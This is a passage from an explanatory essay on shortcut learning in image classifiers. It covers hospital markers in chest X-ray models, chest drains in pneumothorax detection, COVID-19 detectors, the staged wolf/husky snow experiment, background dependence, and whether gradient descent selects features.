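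All five networks used more than the hospital to make their predictions. Each beat the hospital-only program on its internal test. Each also scored above 0.6 in Indiana, where every patient came from the same hospital system, so a rule about Mount Sinai and NIH could not help much.

### Where the metal marker comes in

Radiology technicians place a small metal letter on or beside the patient to mark the left or right side of the body, and hospitals use different styles of letter. The heatmap that people reproduce from the 2018 study highlights one of these markers. The network's task was to identify whether an X-ray came from NIH, Mount Sinai or Indiana, not to detect pneumonia, and the heatmap shows which parts of the image led it to classify the X-ray as NIH.

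The network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, and it didn't need the marker to do so. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and calculated what the network would answer from each region alone. On average, it identified NIH with at least 95% certainty from 35.7 of the 49 regions, and from at least 21 in every image. The regions aren't fully independent, because the answer for each one draws on a wider area of the X-ray than its own square. Even so, painting over the marker would probably leave plenty of other clues, such as the way each hospital's equipment processes or compresses its images.

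None of this shows that a pneumonia detector used the marker, but a blog post by Zech, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, gives a little direct evidence. It includes heatmaps from networks trained to detect disease. In one X-ray with pneumonia, the network's score was higher than for 97% of images, but the lower edges of the picture contributed most to it, and two of the most suspicious areas of the lung lowered it. In other images, side markers and the printed word "PORTABLE" raised the score. These are a few chosen examples, and they don't all support the same conclusion. For enlarged hearts, the network gave weight to the heart as well as the labels.

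A network can also use correlates of disease other than the hospital. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients, so a network that relies on the word "PORTABLE" in the image could still pass a test on images from another hospital. Another of the 2018 networks correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai test images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The researchers later discovered that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a network trained at a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut.

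### What the labels recorded

The networks learned from labels based on radiologists' written reports, not from confirmed cases of pneumonia. At NIH, a program searched the reports using handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a second program to label the rest. In Indiana, people labelled the reports by hand.

The Mount Sinai program labeled an X-ray positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two hospitals used stricter labels. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may reflect how radiologists write reports and how programs label them. Even a perfect reading of the X-ray would not be enough to diagnose pneumonia, because that also requires symptoms, such as those a doctor finds by examining the patient.

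Suppose two patients have the same faint shadow on the lung. The Mount Sinai radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" and the program records a positive, while the NIH image gets a negative label. A network that raises its score for Mount Sinai images will predict both labels correctly, but it gets no better at detecting pneumonia, because the hospital is not evidence of which of these two patients is ill.

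### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The hospital correlates with disease because of how researchers assembled the data, whereas chest drains correlate with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) because doctors insert them to treat it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a version of CheXNet that Zech had reproduced and released. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then checked the test images for drains so that the team could score the network separately on cases with and without them.

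The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The cases without a drain matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. But 80% of the positive test images showed a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already diagnosed the condition.

The 80% figure doesn't fit easily with the others. If the team compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC should be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by the number of cases in each group. An 80% share would give about 0.91. Non-experts later marked drains in 1,692 of 2,665 positive test images from the same collection, or 63%, which would give 0.88. The true share may be closer to 63%.

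A lower score without a drain also doesn't prove that the network used the drain. Doctors tend to put drains into larger collapses, which are easier to see, so a network that examined only the lungs might show a similar gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers further evidence. Networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than the other, and drains were not equally common in men and women. In CheXpert, a large Stanford collection, the difference in detection was significant with the natural distribution of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the sexes for drains. This is hard to explain unless the drain, or something closely tied to it such as the size of the collapse, affected the result.

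### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. They often took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of detector to find out what it relied on. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021 (University of Washington Allen School, 2021).

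DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected largely from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second was meant to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 internally but 0.76 on the second. Those trained on the second had an AUC of 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the first, so taking both kinds of image from one region did not prevent the drop.

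The researchers considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The Spanish positive cases were identified by laboratory tests, so some of those patients might have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

In one demonstration, the researchers then swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on the log-odds scale, which raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still means a probability of almost 99%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much smaller effects, so the changes were not just a reaction to editing.

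This is better evidence that a model used a marker than the pneumonia heatmap is, because the edit changed the output of the disease detector itself. But the marker was only one of several influences, since neither image clearly switched between negative and positive. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image also raised its score, but the probability stayed below 1%. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, it altered the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so the data contained real signs of disease that a detector could learn.

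DeGrave and colleagues also warned that an external AUC of 0.76 may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19, because at a new hospital they can still recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back, and either may accompany COVID-19 there too.

Poorly assembled data made such shortcuts unusually easy to learn. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to detect only differences in sharpness or contrast. They could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as distinctive markers.

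### Do current models still do this?

The pneumonia, pneumothorax and COVID-19 studies are dated. All three used DenseNet-121, a network design from 2017, and Zech and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels. Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a network trained once on a very large collection and then adapted to many tasks. Others are vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image.

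Chest X-ray data still contain traces of each hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could easily learn to tell four widely used chest X-ray collections apart. These traces also affect newer models. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models by checking which X-rays each one represented as most alike. Agreement between models depended more on the source of the images and the direction of the beam than on the medical findings. The researchers also asked two radiologists which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no model matched their choices significantly more often than chance.

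However, such traces of the hospital need not affect a model's diagnoses. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment on UNI, a model for microscope slides of tissue. Filtering UNI's features lowered its AUC from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital, but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying disease. At least on those slides, most of the hospital information was not needed for diagnosis.

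#### Drains again

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the drain comparison on six models trained to match X-rays with radiology reports. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax in patients with drains than in those without. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because the model did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in a separate test.

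In a follow-up on one of the six, MedCLIP, the gap was much smaller. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the model's internal features and obtained an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But their drain group also included 10,494 images without pneumothorax that an automatic labeller had marked as containing a drain. If every patient in a comparison has a drain, detecting drains doesn't help a network identify pneumothorax. The small gap is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on drains, and doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone since 2019. The automatic labels were also unreliable. The researchers inspected five images and found drains in three that the labeller had marked as having none.

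#### Other diseases as a shortcut

Editing the X-ray gives a more direct test. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built RoentMod, a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. They tested four existing models, including the foundation models ELIXR-B and Ark+, and found that adding one disease changed the scores for others in all four. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other condition they tested.

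Patients with one serious condition often have others, so training rewards a model for responding to illness in general by raising several scores at once. Some of the increases may have been correct, because the tool often added diseases the researchers hadn't requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases. When Cooke and colleagues trained a new network on both real and edited X-rays, it relied much less on unrelated diseases, and its AUC improved for five of the six conditions in external tests. However, each edited image had only one requested disease, and the new network tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, though this bias was weaker than the original one.

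#### Answering without the X-ray

With a vision-language model, the wording of the question can also correlate with the finding. If people mostly ask about a finding when it is present, a model can do well by answering "yes". *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that ignores the image can minimise the usual training loss almost as well as one that uses it. In *Mirage*, Asadi (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model ranked first on a standard set of chest X-ray questions without access to any images.

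*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the X-ray by replacing it with another patient's and keeping the question the same. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient also has the finding, and change if the new patient doesn't. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4 changed about 15% of its correct answers when the label changed and 14% when it didn't, so its changes had little to do with the finding. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B did use the image, changing 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the label changed and 22% to 26% when it didn't.

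The researchers also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the disease. Those three models still kept between two-thirds and four-fifths of their correct "yes" answers. Some images had a second affected area that was still visible, but the models also kept correct answers on images with only one marked area. They may have been using other signs of illness, or answering partly from the question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models and comparison systems scored between 50% and 73%. All of these systems had publicly available weights, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models would do.

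Because the labels for most of these questions came from reports, Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, repeated their pneumothorax detection test on images in which radiologists had outlined each collapse. Lingshu-7B found 86% of the 432 cases and MedGemma-4B found 47%. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed every case, including the 144 largest.

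Neither reliance on drains nor an inability to pick up signs of pneumothorax explains those two failures. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could detect pneumothorax, even though the models never reported it. When Kale and Bajwa asked Qwen2.5-VL about drains in 150 of the positive images from the NIH collection, it reported a drain in 52.7% of them. The 2019 network seemed to detect collapsed lungs partly from the drains, whereas Qwen2.5-VL could often report the drain but still answered that the lung had not collapsed.

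## What can be learned from a wolf detector that was built to rely on snow?

With rulers, ink and hospital markers, researchers had to work out afterwards what the training pictures contained and how this had affected the classifier. In the best-known example of a shortcut, the people who trained a network to tell wolves from huskies deliberately chose photographs that would make it detect snow instead. In the popular version, which is wrong, the network seemed good at telling the animals apart until its makers discovered that it was only detecting snow.

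### Twenty photographs

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual answers. To test whether LIME helps people notice a bad classifier, the researchers trained a bad wolf-or-husky classifier "intentionally." They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through Inception, a network that Google had already trained, and took the numbers from one of its early layers instead of its final answer. They then trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted total of those numbers into a probability.

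On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The paper gives no counts for this test, such as how many pictures had snow or how many, if any, broke the pattern.

The classifier was probably closer to a detector of brightness near the bottom of the picture than to a detector of snow. Each number from such an early layer depends on only a small patch of the picture, so it can indicate that the patch is pale and smooth but hardly that it is snow. The logistic regression could also weight the same pattern differently in each part of the picture.

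A rough replication supports this. Van Busschbach (2023), in the bachelor's thesis *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, trained a logistic regression directly on the pixels of 20 photographs, again with snow in the lower half of every wolf picture and none in the husky pictures. The ten test photographs followed the same pattern, so a true snow detector would have classified all of them correctly, but this model got only seven right. Raw pixels are a poorer starting point than Inception's features, so the original classifier may have done better.

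We know how snow was distributed in the wolf classifier's training pictures and, at least roughly, how the classifier behaved, whereas the studies of rulers and ink don't give us both. But the researchers did not train a second wolf classifier for comparison on pictures in which snow and wolves were uncorrelated.

### What LIME showed the students

To explain one answer, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the picture, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then approximates the classifier's scores with a simple formula, *g* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …, where *z*₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and *w*₁ estimates how much that patch adds to the score. LIME chooses the weights to minimise the sum of π(*f* − *g*)² over all the copies, where *f* is the classifier's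 score for a copy and π is larger for copies closer to the original. The formula can include only a limited number of patches, and LIME displays the ones that add most to the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten photographs and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight answers were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

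| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look or from students guessing what the researchers wanted. Those effects alone probably would not have led 13 more students to mention the snow.

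The test also favoured LIME, because snow covers a distinct area that a few patches can pick out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no set of patches could explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The traces of the hospital that Zech and colleagues found would be hard to display too, because they are spread across most of each X-ray. Greying out a patch removes both the snow and its whiteness, so LIME can't show which one the classifier responds to. Van Busschbach found that the explanations depended heavily on the settings used to make the altered copies.

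### How the staging disappeared

Within a year, some accounts omitted that the detector's reliance on snow was deliberate. *Husky or wolf?* (2017), an article from the University of California, Irvine, reports a talk that Sameer Singh, one of the original paper's three authors, gave after moving there. In this version, one of his students made a wolf-or-dog classifier in a few hours that "seemed to work—at first", and Singh then showed that it was only recognising snow. Singh may well have explained in the talk that the fault was deliberate, but the article doesn't mention it.

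*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes another account from the same summer, by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, in which the wolves stood on snow, the dogs stood on grass, and the network "learned incorrectly". The essay corrects this account using the original paper and jokes that in 25 years students will hear about ecologists who trained a network to count wolves. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company blog post, is less accurate still. It says that the snow was behind the huskies, so the classifier mistook a wolf in snow for a husky, and that the researchers found the problem when they "looked a little closer".

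Academic papers have made the same mistake. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) calls the classifier a typical example of undesired bias, in which the data lead a model "inadvertently" to learn a biased decision. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as a "Clever Hans" predictor without mentioning that the researchers deliberately built it to rely on snow.

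### Two aims and a borrowed network

The missing detail changes what the classifier's response to snow was for. In the accidental version, the designers ended up with a snow detector when they wanted a wolf detector. In the real experiment, "the intended function" is ambiguous. The labels recorded the animal in each picture, and the researchers presented the classifier to the students as a way of telling wolves from huskies. But they had also chosen the photographs to make it use the snow, because they wanted to see whether people would notice. Calling the husky in the snow a wolf was therefore an error in the nominal task, but it was the behavior the researchers needed for their experiment.

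Suppose another team had collected the same 20 photographs, overlooked the snow, and trained a classifier in the same way. The two classifiers would have the same weights and give the same answers. They would also have the same function if function comes from training. If it comes from intention, the other team's classifier malfunctions on the husky in the snow, while Ribeiro's may be working properly, depending on whose intention counts and for what.

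The training in this experiment also changed unusually little. The 20 photographs determined only the weights of the logistic regression. Its input features had formed earlier, when Google trained Inception for other purposes, and did not change. A feature that responds to pale, smooth patches may have helped Inception to recognise clouds, plates or polar bears. The new training only made that feature count towards "wolf", and it is debatable whether this amounts to selecting it.

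Later researchers have studied the two stages separately. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests how easily a shortcut classifier can be trained on fixed features, which is essentially the kind of classifier Ribeiro and colleagues built. Other experiments in the study train the whole network, so an unreliable cue can affect the features as well as the readout.

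### Shortcuts that nobody staged

A horse classifier provides a real example of the same kind. Some of the horse pictures in a widely used collection, Pascal VOC 2007, have a copyright watermark in the bottom left corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined an older type of classifier, not a deep network, and found that it relied on the watermark more than anything else to recognise the horse in one such picture. When the researchers edited the watermark out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. A deep network that they examined for comparison relied on the animals themselves.

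*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examined how ResNet50, a standard network that was not deliberately built to rely on a shortcut, distinguishes Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, a very similar breed. Most of the patterns the network used were parts of the dog, such as eyes, noses and pointed ears, but it also used grass and the tops of human heads.

#### Animals in unfamiliar places

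*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) begins with three photographs of cows and the tags a commercial image-tagging service gave them. The service tagged a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and it tagged another seaside picture "mammal" but not "cow".

Three photographs are weak evidence, so the researchers turned to camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of these places, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten on other days and on pictures from nine of the other places.

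The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. Training a network on pictures cropped to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. This narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, but errors were still more than twice as common at the new places.

Cropping removes most of the scenery, so the background can't easily explain all of the remaining gap. A rectangle around an animal still includes some of its surroundings, but the new places also differed in lighting, camera and viewing angle. Some of the first gap may have come from the network recognising the place itself. Each place had its own mix of species, so the place would help to predict the animal, as the hospital helped Zech's networks to predict the diagnosis. Beery and colleagues did not test for this. *WildIng* (2026) combines their pictures with pictures from the Serengeti to test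 whether wildlife models transfer from one region to another.

#### Swapping the background

Changing the background while keeping the object gives more direct evidence. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted pictures from ImageNet, a large collection used to train many networks, into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one set, the new background came from a picture in the same category, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In another set, it came from a picture in a random category.

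The pictures with a new background of the same category and those with a random background contain the same rough edges and other traces of editing, so a difference in accuracy between the two sets should come from the background. Networks trained on all of ImageNet did 6 to 14 percentage points worse with random backgrounds, and those trained on only the nine categories did 13 to 22 points worse. Comparing two edited sets was necessary because the editing itself lowered accuracy a lot. ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet, classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% with a new background of the same category, and 76.3% with a random one. Changing the background's category therefore accounts for only six points of the 20-point drop between the original pictures and those with random backgrounds.

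Xiao and colleagues also tested the worst case and found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the many available backgrounds caused the network to classify the object under the background's category instead of its own. A single insect background could cause up to 52% of non-insect objects to be classified as insects.

They then trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate on such pictures than a network trained on the originals. Some of that gain could come from getting used to pasted objects. But on pictures with the object removed, the new network scored 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing, whereas networks trained on backgrounds alone scored 40% to 50%. As with the hospitals, breaking the link between the correlate and the label in the training data produced a network that relied much less on the correlate.

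The network trained on random backgrounds did slightly worse on the original pictures, where the background is informative. People also use backgrounds, especially when an object is blurred. A biologist who moves a camera trap to a new valley has more reason to call relying on the background a shortcut than someone sorting holiday photographs does.

### Do current models still depend on backgrounds?

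Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks made better use of backgrounds and were misled by them less often. More recent tests show that classifiers still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on objects placed in scenes that ranged from closely related to very different. They treated two categories as closely related if the readouts of ten existing classifiers gave them similar weights. Every model became less accurate as the background became less related to the object, with a total drop of about 9 to 19 percentage points.

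The size of the drop can't be compared directly with the earlier one, because these models sorted images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories instead of nine, and the scenes went from the most similar to the most dissimilar. Many of the models, including ResNet-50, are also years old, so the results don't show how well the best commercial models of 2026 would do.

The models relied mainly on the object. Placing it on a plain or noisy background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points from the original photograph. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. Their wrong guesses were often closely related to the right answer.

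Nature scenes tended to make unrelated objects harder to recognise, but some scenes of human surroundings made them easier to recognise. The steady decline also appeared with measures of relatedness based on several other vision models, but not with one based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The decline therefore depends on what image classifiers learn to treat as unrelated, which may differ from what a person would consider unrelated.

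Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one of the models, which divides the picture into small squares and combines information from all of them to produce an answer. In some of its errors, the internal states for many squares indicated the right object, but the final answer was wrong. The right answer was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the top answer with the second-ranked one corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 right answers wrong. The researchers chose the rule using the same pictures, so it might do less well on new ones. In most of the extra errors with unrelated backgrounds, however, the states for only a few squares indicated the right object.

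Background dependence is harder to define for large vision-language models, because they do not learn from a single set of labels. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues for testing them on correlations that arise outside contrived tasks. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that models may report objects that aren't in the picture because those objects usually appear in such a setting. Measuring the effect of the background is difficult even for CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions. An earlier benchmark sorted animal pictures into easy and hard sets by how well CLIP did on them. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested 18 versions of CLIP on more carefully controlled pictures, such a split can't isolate the background's effect.

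Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found a way to make such models much less dependent on the background. In CLIP and the similar SigLIP 2, the numbers that represent a scene are roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. They used this property, with artificial pictures, to train representations that change little when the background does. They then tested the method on Waterbirds, with training data in which every waterbird appears against water and every landbird against land. Accuracy was over 90% even for the hardest combination of bird and background. As with the 20 wolf and husky photographs, the readout could not learn to separate the animal from its surroundings using the training pictures alone, but this time the features it used had already been trained to vary little with the background.

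## What did training select the feature for?

The wolf classifier was trained on photographs chosen so that snow matched the label every time. But training can also favour, at least at first, a correlate that matches the label less reliably than the best signs of the target do. A calculation with two cues shows how.

### Two cues and the first step of training

Suppose half the pictures in a collection show malignant moles and half show benign ones, and a network has only two features. One responds to the lesion's appearance and agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures, and the other responds to rulers and agrees with it in 80%. Each cue counts as +1 when it points to "malignant" and −1 when it points to "benign" (so a missing ruler counts as −1), and the label, *y*, is coded the same way. Rulers are sharp and look much alike, so suppose also that the ruler feature's signal is twice as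 strong, +2 or −2.

The network multiplies each feature, *x*, by a weight and adds the results to get a score, *s*. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the cross-entropy (or logistic) loss is ln(1 + exp(−*ys*)). Gradient descent reduces this loss by changing each weight in proportion to the average of *xy*/(1 + exp(*ys*)) over all the pictures.

Both weights start at zero, so every score is zero and the denominator of that fraction is 2. The first update is therefore half the signal strength times the average product of cue and label. The product is +1 when the cue and the label agree and −1 when they disagree, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the lesion and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the ruler.

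| | Lesion cue | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the label | 90% | 80% |
| Average product of cue and label | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Signal strength | 1 | 2 |
| First update to the weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Effect of that update on the score | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Effect on the score at the end of training | 2.20 | 1.39 |

The ruler's weight grows faster than the lesion's, although the ruler is the less reliable cue. Since that weight also multiplies a stronger signal, after one step the ruler affects the score three times as much as the lesion does. If the engineers stopped training there, the network would follow the ruler whenever the two cues disagreed, and would classify 80% of the pictures correctly instead of 90%.

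In such a simple network, the ruler's lead is temporary. Pictures that the network already classifies correctly and confidently add little to the next update, so the pictures it gets wrong matter more and more, and the ruler is wrong more often than the lesion. If the two cues make their mistakes independently, the lesion eventually contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to the score and the ruler ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, regardless of signal strength. The trained network follows the lesion when the cues conflict, but it still uses the ruler. Placing a ruler beside a benign-looking mole raises the estimated probability of cancer from 3% to 31%, the correct estimate for this collection.

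If rulers appear equally often with both labels, the average product is zero and so is the ruler's first update, however strong its signal. The weight then stays at zero as long as rulers are also unrelated to how the lesions look. But if dermatologists put rulers beside the worse-looking moles, the ruler's weight becomes negative once the lesion's weight has grown, because a ruler helps pick out the benign moles that look malignant. So balancing rulers across the labels doesn't always make a network ignore them.

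### Predictive cues and easy ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can use it. The researchers generated artificial data in which each example was a list of 100 numbers with two cues mixed in. The "core" cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability and signal strength of the "shortcut" cue. Since even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, they measured how much more each network relied on it than that classifier did.

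When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. They could also prefer the less predictive cue if its signal was strong enough. The excess reliance remained, for example, when the shortcut matched the label only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong, and it was greater in networks with more layers.

Linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums, showed little of this bias, as the two-cue calculation suggests. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as units that output zero for any negative input, was enough to produce the bias. The two-cue example explains why a network may rely more on a ruler early in training, but a lasting preference for the ruler needs a nonlinear network.

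Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer of this kind. Such a network is biased towards the cue with the larger value of *aμ*, where *a* is the strength of the signal and *μ* is the distance of each category's average from the midpoint between them, in standard deviations. If the lesion is right 90% of the time, its *μ* is about 1.28, and if the ruler is right 80% of the time, its *μ* is about 0.84. With a signal strength of 1 for the lesion and 2 for the ruler, *aμ* is about 1.28 for the lesion and 1.68 for the ruler, so the network is biased towards the ruler. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two cues differ only in the ninth derivative of the quantity the researchers analysed, so the formula predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

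Networks trained on images showed the same preference. ResNet-18, a standard image network, classified images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. It relied on the larger shape even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. In another experiment, the network learned to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against a mismatched background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the network more accurate on these images.

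If size matters this much, the look of a hospital's X-rays is an especially easy cue, because it covers most of the image. A ruler takes up less space, but it may be easy to learn because networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call "simplicity bias". Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks usually favoured the cue that, before training began, was easiest to read from their internal states. A skin-cancer network that starts with features learned from everyday photographs may already respond to straight lines and printed marks, but it would have to learn to detect the irregular pigment of a melanoma.

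An easy cue can also slow the learning of a harder one. Suppose the network in the two-cue example has learned only the ruler, which now contributes 1.39 to the score. The lesion still predicts the label as well as before, but its next update is about 0.26 instead of 0.40 because the ruler has already reduced the error on most of the pictures.

### Pictures as players in a game

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes training using evolutionary game theory, which studies how more successful strategies spread through a population. The players are the training pictures, rather than networks or features. Each picture pushes the network's weights towards either a core feature or a shortcut, and its payoff is the amount by which its own loss falls. More pictures adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, while a few switch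 at random, which corresponds to mutation.

The outcome depends on how many pictures contribute to each update. If every update averages over the whole collection, the population almost always ends up with the shortcut strategy as random switching becomes rare. If each update uses a small random group, called a mini-batch, the population ends up with the core strategy. The core strategy works best when most of the other pictures use it too, and the shortcut is safer when the strategies are mixed. A mini-batch can happen to contain mostly core-strategy pictures, which then do well enough for their strategy to spread.

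Li and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the colour matching the label about 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation among the images and digit category for 16.6%, so colour was the easier cue in much the same sense as before. The images' effects on the weights still grouped them by colour after training on the whole collection at once, but by digit after training in mini-batches of 128. Accuracy on new images of the same kind was 97.10% with the whole collection and 98.06% with mini-batches. That difference is weak evidence about reliance on colour, because colour still predicted the label well in those test images.

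The model can't fully explain shortcuts, because engineers train nearly all large networks in mini-batches and shortcuts still appear. The proofs assume that separate groups of neurons already handle the core feature and the shortcut. They also define a core feature as one that always matches the true answer, which no visible sign of melanoma does. The evolutionary vocabulary doesn't settle whether training selects features either, since what spreads in this population is a way for pictures to influence the weights.

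### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

If gradient descent is not a kind of selection, the ruler feature has no selected-effect function, no matter how much training strengthened it. Traditional versions of selected-effect theory are hard to apply to a network because they require reproduction, and a network's weights do not reproduce.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops this requirement. He holds that a trait's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce more than its rivals in a population, or to be retained when they were not. Neurons don't reproduce, but one can outlast another because of what it does. An infant can learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and the piercing cry then has a function that evolution did not give it. Garson argues that functions acquired in these ways still explain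 why a trait is there and still allow it to malfunction, which are the main reasons for accepting the traditional theory.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions. In one of his examples, people learn to press the F key when they see a certain image because doing so earns them points. The points explain why the habit persists, and we don't also have to explain why people want them. A rat's learned habit of pressing a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres also has a function, even though the habit is bad for the rat. By the same reasoning, the labels can explain why a classifier keeps giving weight to rulers, whatever the engineers' reasons for wanting those labels, and that weighting can have a function even if it is useless to the engineers.

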